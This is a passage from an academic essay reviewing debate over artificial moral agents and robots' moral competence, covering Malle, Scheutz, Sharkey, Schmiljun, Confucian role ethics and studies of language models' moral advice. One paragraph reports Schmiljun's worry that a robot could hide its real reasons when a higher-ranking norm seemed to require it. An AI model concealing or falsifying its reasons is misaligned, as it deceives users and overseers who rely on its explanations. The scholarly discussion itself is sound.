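Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by proposing a moratorium on the commercialization of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Academics could still study them. The moratorium would not have stopped the Navy grant, which paid for research, and it might not apply to a military that developed such robots for its own use.

Their main argument does not justify a ban. It may be foolish to make a product for poor reasons, but banning it requires evidence that selling it would do harm. The most plausible harm is the risk that buyers will be deceived about what the robot is. A 2020 commentary in the same journal called it paternalistic to protect willing users by restricting what they can buy, and noted other ways to deal with misleading claims. Regulators could, for instance, control how companies advertise the robots.

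Winfield called the proposed moratorium premature, because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. This is a weak objection, because a moratorium is easiest to impose before companies have anything to sell. Winfield still wanted the public consulted before anyone used AMAs, and wanted them regulated more strictly than other robots.

### Later assessments

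Sison and Redín side with van Wynsberghe and Robbins for deeper reasons drawn from Aristotle. They argue that a robot can choose the means to a goal, but its program sets the goal. A moral agent also chooses its goals, and it has to exercise judgment in every part of life, while a robot may be expert in only one. They conclude that an explicit ethical agent is just following an algorithm that happens to contain ethical rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins invited machine ethicists to offer better reasons for building AMAs, but no such reason could answer Sison and Redín's objection, because it denies that the machines would be moral agents at all. The objection is weaker against Malle's more modest claim that a robot could have some moral abilities without being a full moral agent.

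In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers on the subject published between 2017 and 2024. They counted one that openly favored developing AMAs, Formosa and Ryan's, two that clearly opposed it, and seven that were neutral. A single reviewer chose the papers, so the count is a poor measure of opinion in the field. Reiter and colleagues could not decide clearly between the two sides, but suggested that AMAs may work best as tools that assist human judgment. Two of their examples of AI in morally sensitive work, software that helps nurses with triage and software that advises judges, already leave the decision to a person, much as Corti does.

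Neither Malle nor Scheutz seems to have answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins by name, and neither contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues. Scheutz's 2017 article cannot be a response, because it came out less than two months before the critique. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), published after the critique, Malle, Bello and Scheutz repeated that robots entering human societies must conform to norms, and worked out how such robots would have to represent, organize and learn them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could agree that a robot nurse should behave acceptably and still want a human to decide about the morphine.

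## Whether knowing and following norms is enough

Several critics who read Malle and Scheutz closely have questioned whether a robot nurse that behaved acceptably on every shift would be moral or merely well trained. Some think robots lack something that morality requires, while others want to keep the goal of a morally competent robot but change what that competence includes.

### Feeling, bodies and blame

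In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey found Malle's five components a useful account of what moral competence requires. But the account was only an analysis, without a working robot or simulation, and existing machines could do very little. Alan Winfield's robots could stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole, but sometimes dithered when two needed rescuing at once. Susan and Michael Anderson's robot decided whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal. Another program learned from stories to obtain a drug legitimately instead of stealing it.

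Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, also doubted that better engineering would close the gap. She drew on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. An animal feels bad when it or its young are in danger, and humans extend this concern to other people. Sharkey argued that a robot without a living body feels no pain and has no concern for itself to extend to others. Her argument gives a reason for Noel Sharkey's remark that a robot with ethical rules will not care.

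Malle had argued that robots need less empathy than people, because people need it partly to keep their selfish goals in check and robots have no selfish goals. A robot may still have to act in a caring way to win trust. This is only a partial answer, because a robot built to save a care company staff time could pursue that goal as single-mindedly as any selfish person.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Sharkey also discusses, agrees that morality does not require empathy, but he thinks that moral judgment and motivation require emotions such as anger. Malle found little evidence that moral judgment requires emotions. Prinz's argument is about people, who may need emotions to do what a robot's program could do without them.

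Malle and some of the skeptics agree more about blame than they seem to. Malle requires only that a robot be able to learn from blame, not that it have free will in any deeper sense. Sharkey cites a similar test from Keith Miller and colleagues, who say a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them and reprogram itself to do better. The robot Malle describes would pass this test, though Winfield's robots do not.

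Sharkey still holds that the people who build and deploy a robot are responsible for what it does, and she worries that calling it "moral" will help them forget this. Malle's more recent work is about whom people blame rather than who deserves blame, so it does not settle who is responsible. In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 7,000 participants. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, but blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

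Sharkey concludes that the responsible course is to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence, meaning ambiguous ones that require understanding the people involved. An autopilot can land a plane without such understanding, but a robot nanny has to decide when to stop a child from doing something, and even a robot bartender has to decide whom to stop serving. Wendell Wallach had suggested building such systems and testing them to find their limits. Sharkey replies that nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot to learn that it would be bad for them.

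### From narrow scenarios to language models

Sharkey's complaint that ethical machines worked only in narrow scenarios is out of date, at least for moral judgment and conversation. Language models can discuss almost any moral problem a person describes. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing and then correct them with human feedback, which is close to Malle's proposal that robots learn norms from novels, films and conversations.

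*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the New York Times ethics column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues set a harder test in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), comparing six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. These scenarios required detecting a morally charged situation, which Scheutz had listed as an unsolved problem. The result may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

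Good answers may also come from imitation. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) objected for this reason to putting language models in robots. They called the method "fabrication by imitation", because the model produces likely text without regard to whether it is true. A chatbot's wrong answer about a restaurant's opening hours may do little harm, but a wrong answer about medicine could kill someone.

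They were writing about GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, but the worry has persisted. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). Most tests measure only moral performance.

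This progress therefore weakens Sharkey's practical case for keeping robots out of morally sensitive roles, but not her argument about feeling and living bodies.

### Whose norms, and what else a robot needs

Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, asked whether engineers should give a robot all the norms on the planet or a different set for each country. Malle's answer is that a robot should learn the norms of its community and apply them according to context. This deals with differences between countries, but somebody still has to decide whom the robot learns from.

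Schmiljun, a philosopher at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks Malle underrates emotion, since psychologists have found that much human judgment is intuitive and emotional. This describes people well but is weaker as an argument about robots. His more troubling point is that a robot able to examine its own reasons might hide them if a higher-ranking norm seemed to require it. Malle wants people to trust robots partly because robots can explain themselves, and that trust would be misplaced if the explanations were false.

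Schmiljun's main conclusion is that a robot with all five components would be a person, or close enough that we would have to accept it as one. It would make its own decisions, know its reasons and blame others, which philosophers often treat as marks of a person. But he also quotes a stricter test from Robert Sparrow, who thinks machines will be people when letting one "die" poses the same moral dilemma as letting a human die. A robot could have all five components and still fail Sparrow's test if people felt free to switch it off to save a patient.

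Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, is more sympathetic to the program but rejects the idea that moral competence is made up of components. Schmiljun thinks that by allowing a robot to have some competences and lack others, Malle treats them as separate objects that an engineer can change or leave out at will.

He prefers the theory of the psychologist Georg Lind, in which moral competence and moral orientation are two inseparable aspects of moral behavior. Orientation is the kind of principle a person prefers to act on. At the lowest level this may be avoiding injury to oneself, at the next, respect for law and order, and at the highest, a universal principle of justice. Competence is the ability to apply such principles consistently in different situations, and to settle conflicts by thinking and discussion instead of force or deceit.

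The theories are more similar than this suggests. Schmiljun compares Lind's orientation to Malle's system of norms, and Lind's competence to Malle's judgment and decision making. Lind also ranks universal principles above the conventions of a particular society. Malle's norms include abstract values, but he does not say that these always outrank local rules. Schmiljun leaves open how to turn Lind's six types of orientation into algorithms.

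### Roles in place of general rules

Williams and colleagues also accept that robots need moral competence, but they would base it on Confucian role ethics, the view that a person's duties come from their roles in relationships, such as friend, parent or teacher. They think Western ethics, with its universal rules, puts too much weight on individual freedom and too little on caring for others.

Their robot would represent its relationships as well as its norms. They propose five basic ones: owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. A rule then takes the form

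R ∧ C ⇒ A

where R is a relationship, C the context and A the action that suits them. For example, if X is a police officer, Y is a driver, X is on duty and Y is speeding, then X may give Y a ticket. Each part of the rule also carries a lower and an upper probability, because the robot may be mistaken about who someone is or what is going on.

A role can also change how the robot explains itself. If someone tells it to fetch another person's wallet, it can explain its refusal by saying that stealing is wrong, or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend would not take it.

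The formula makes the proposal look more like an addition to Malle's than an alternative to it. The formula is still a norm, one of its conditions is a relationship, and Malle's norms already depend on context. Wen, Han and Williams later argued in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* for combining general norms with Confucian roles.

The criticism about individual freedom is also a poor fit for Malle, who treats norms as a community's way of regulating its members.

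### Should a robot rebuke people?

A robot can unintentionally influence people's norms. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which a person tells a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contains two. The robot only asks which one, and so seems to accept the order. After reading or watching this exchange, participants were more inclined to think that destroying a computer was permissible.

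Zhu and colleagues conclude that a robot should object when someone is about to do wrong, and sometimes blame the person outright, even when that is impolite. In the Confucian tradition, a good friend criticizes you when you are about to do wrong, and your shame helps you improve. They want the robot to speak up before the person acts, while criticism can still change what the person does. But they admit that a strong rebuke may not suit every relationship, and that a polite hint may work better on someone already reflective.

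Team members then tested whether the wording of a robot's moral advice matters. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies* (2023), Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades, watched a video of a small humanoid robot, and then did the same with a second passage. The robot told one group that they were obligated to provide good data if they accepted payment. It told another that "a good paid research participant" helps researchers by providing good data. It only thanked the control group and told them to continue.

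The experiments differed in when participants filled out a questionnaire about doing paid work well. The table shows how strongly the data from each experiment supported an effect of the robot's message on accuracy. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the message affected accuracy than if it did not. Values between one third and three are inconclusive.

| Participants | Questionnaire before first task | Questionnaire between message and second task | Bayes factor |
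|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Yes | Yes | 0.49 |
| 48 | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| 108 | No | No | 0.11 |
| 105 | No | Yes | 15.1 |

In the last experiment, people who heard the role-based message improved more than either other group. Wen and colleagues had expected the norm-based message to work better in such a short encounter. They suggest that the questionnaire gave people a chance to reflect on their role, though its wording also echoed the role-based message. This improvement was one of only two effects they found in 16 comparisons across all the experiments and measures. The other was a more positive attitude toward careful work among people who heard the role-based message in the second experiment.

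In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested this explanation on 119 people. All of them heard one of the two moral messages, and half then had to write about it for at least six minutes. On average, those who wrote made 3.6 fewer errors on the second task than on the first, while the others made 0.2 fewer. The Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.8. The Bayes factor for a difference between the norm-based and role-based messages was 0.19, which is evidence against a difference.

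This is weak support for basing a robot's speech on roles. It is unclear whether the robot helped, because everyone who did the writing exercise in the second study had first heard a moral message. Six minutes of thinking about data quality might have had the same effect on its own. The support is also weak because counting articles carefully is only a modest moral achievement.

Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, raises a different problem for the idea that robots should make people feel ashamed, which is that robots sometimes seem to help because people do not feel judged by them. Students revise their essays more when they believe the feedback comes from a machine, apparently because they do not take it as a personal attack. Language students with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment, and later improved significantly.

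Elder tries to reconcile the two sets of findings. In the Confucian view, mature shame means measuring oneself against an ideal observer rather than fearing the opinion of whoever is watching. A robot, like a cartoon of a person, has enough character to play a teacher or friend but lacks the history that makes human criticism feel hostile. People might therefore find it easier to reflect on a robot's rebuke. This is plausible but untested. It also suggests a limit on the design, since a robot that blames people too convincingly may lose the advantage of not seeming to judge them.

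### Can a rule-follower belong to a moral community?

The philosopher Dane Gogoshin defends robots that simply follow moral rules. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin finds that people's actual practices of holding each other responsible mostly reflect and encourage a limited kind of agency, which some robots could have. If engineers can build robots that reliably follow moral rules, those robots could be responsible enough to join the moral community. Where they fell short, they could be held to account through other arrangements, as people with similar shortcomings should be.

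Sparrow takes the opposite view in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. He concludes that a machine, which has no such life, could at best produce a shallow imitation of ethics.

Gogoshin's argument is stronger for ordinary situations, in which communities mostly ask their members to follow the rules and respond to criticism, while Sparrow's is stronger for the less common ones in which someone has to oppose the rules.

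### An illustration: the half past six bedtime

Suppose the staff of a care home put every resident to bed at half past six because it suits the evening shift. New employees learn the custom in their first week, and the residents stopped complaining long ago. The custom still wrongs the residents, who are adults and would like to stay up.

A robot that learned its norms from this staff would learn the bedtime as a norm, since the staff follow it and disapprove of anyone who does not. It would politely take residents to bed on time. If a new nurse let a resident stay up to watch a film, the robot would register a violation. If its designers had followed the advice of Zhu and colleagues, it might rebuke the nurse, and its influence would help keep a bad custom going.

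Malle's account gives the robot some grounds for condemning the custom. Concrete rules are supposed to serve broader values, and a robot that had also learned about respect from novels and films could notice that this rule is disrespectful. But Malle does not say that respect must take priority. Context helps determine which norm matters most, and here the people correcting the robot would tell it that bedtime comes first. If the wider society also thought that old people's wishes did not matter, the robot might have no norm on which to base an objection.

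Human reformers often depend on values that their opponents already hold, so this weakness is not unique to robots. But a resident lying awake at seven o'clock can object without knowing of any norm that supports her. The robot could learn from her objection if its designers let residents correct it. Malle's account allows this but does not require it.

The universal principles in Lind's theory would give the robot firmer grounds for objecting, if someone chose the right ones. A Confucian robot could say that a good carer would not do this, but not if it had learned from the same staff what a good carer does. It would need an independent idea of benevolence and a willingness to challenge people above it. Elder, in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, notes that the tradition includes a duty to remonstrate with one's elders when they are wrong, and a robot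 might have the same duty to a manager.

Amanda Sharkey would keep the robot out of such decisions. That would spare the residents constant enforcement by a robot, but they would still be in bed by half past six.
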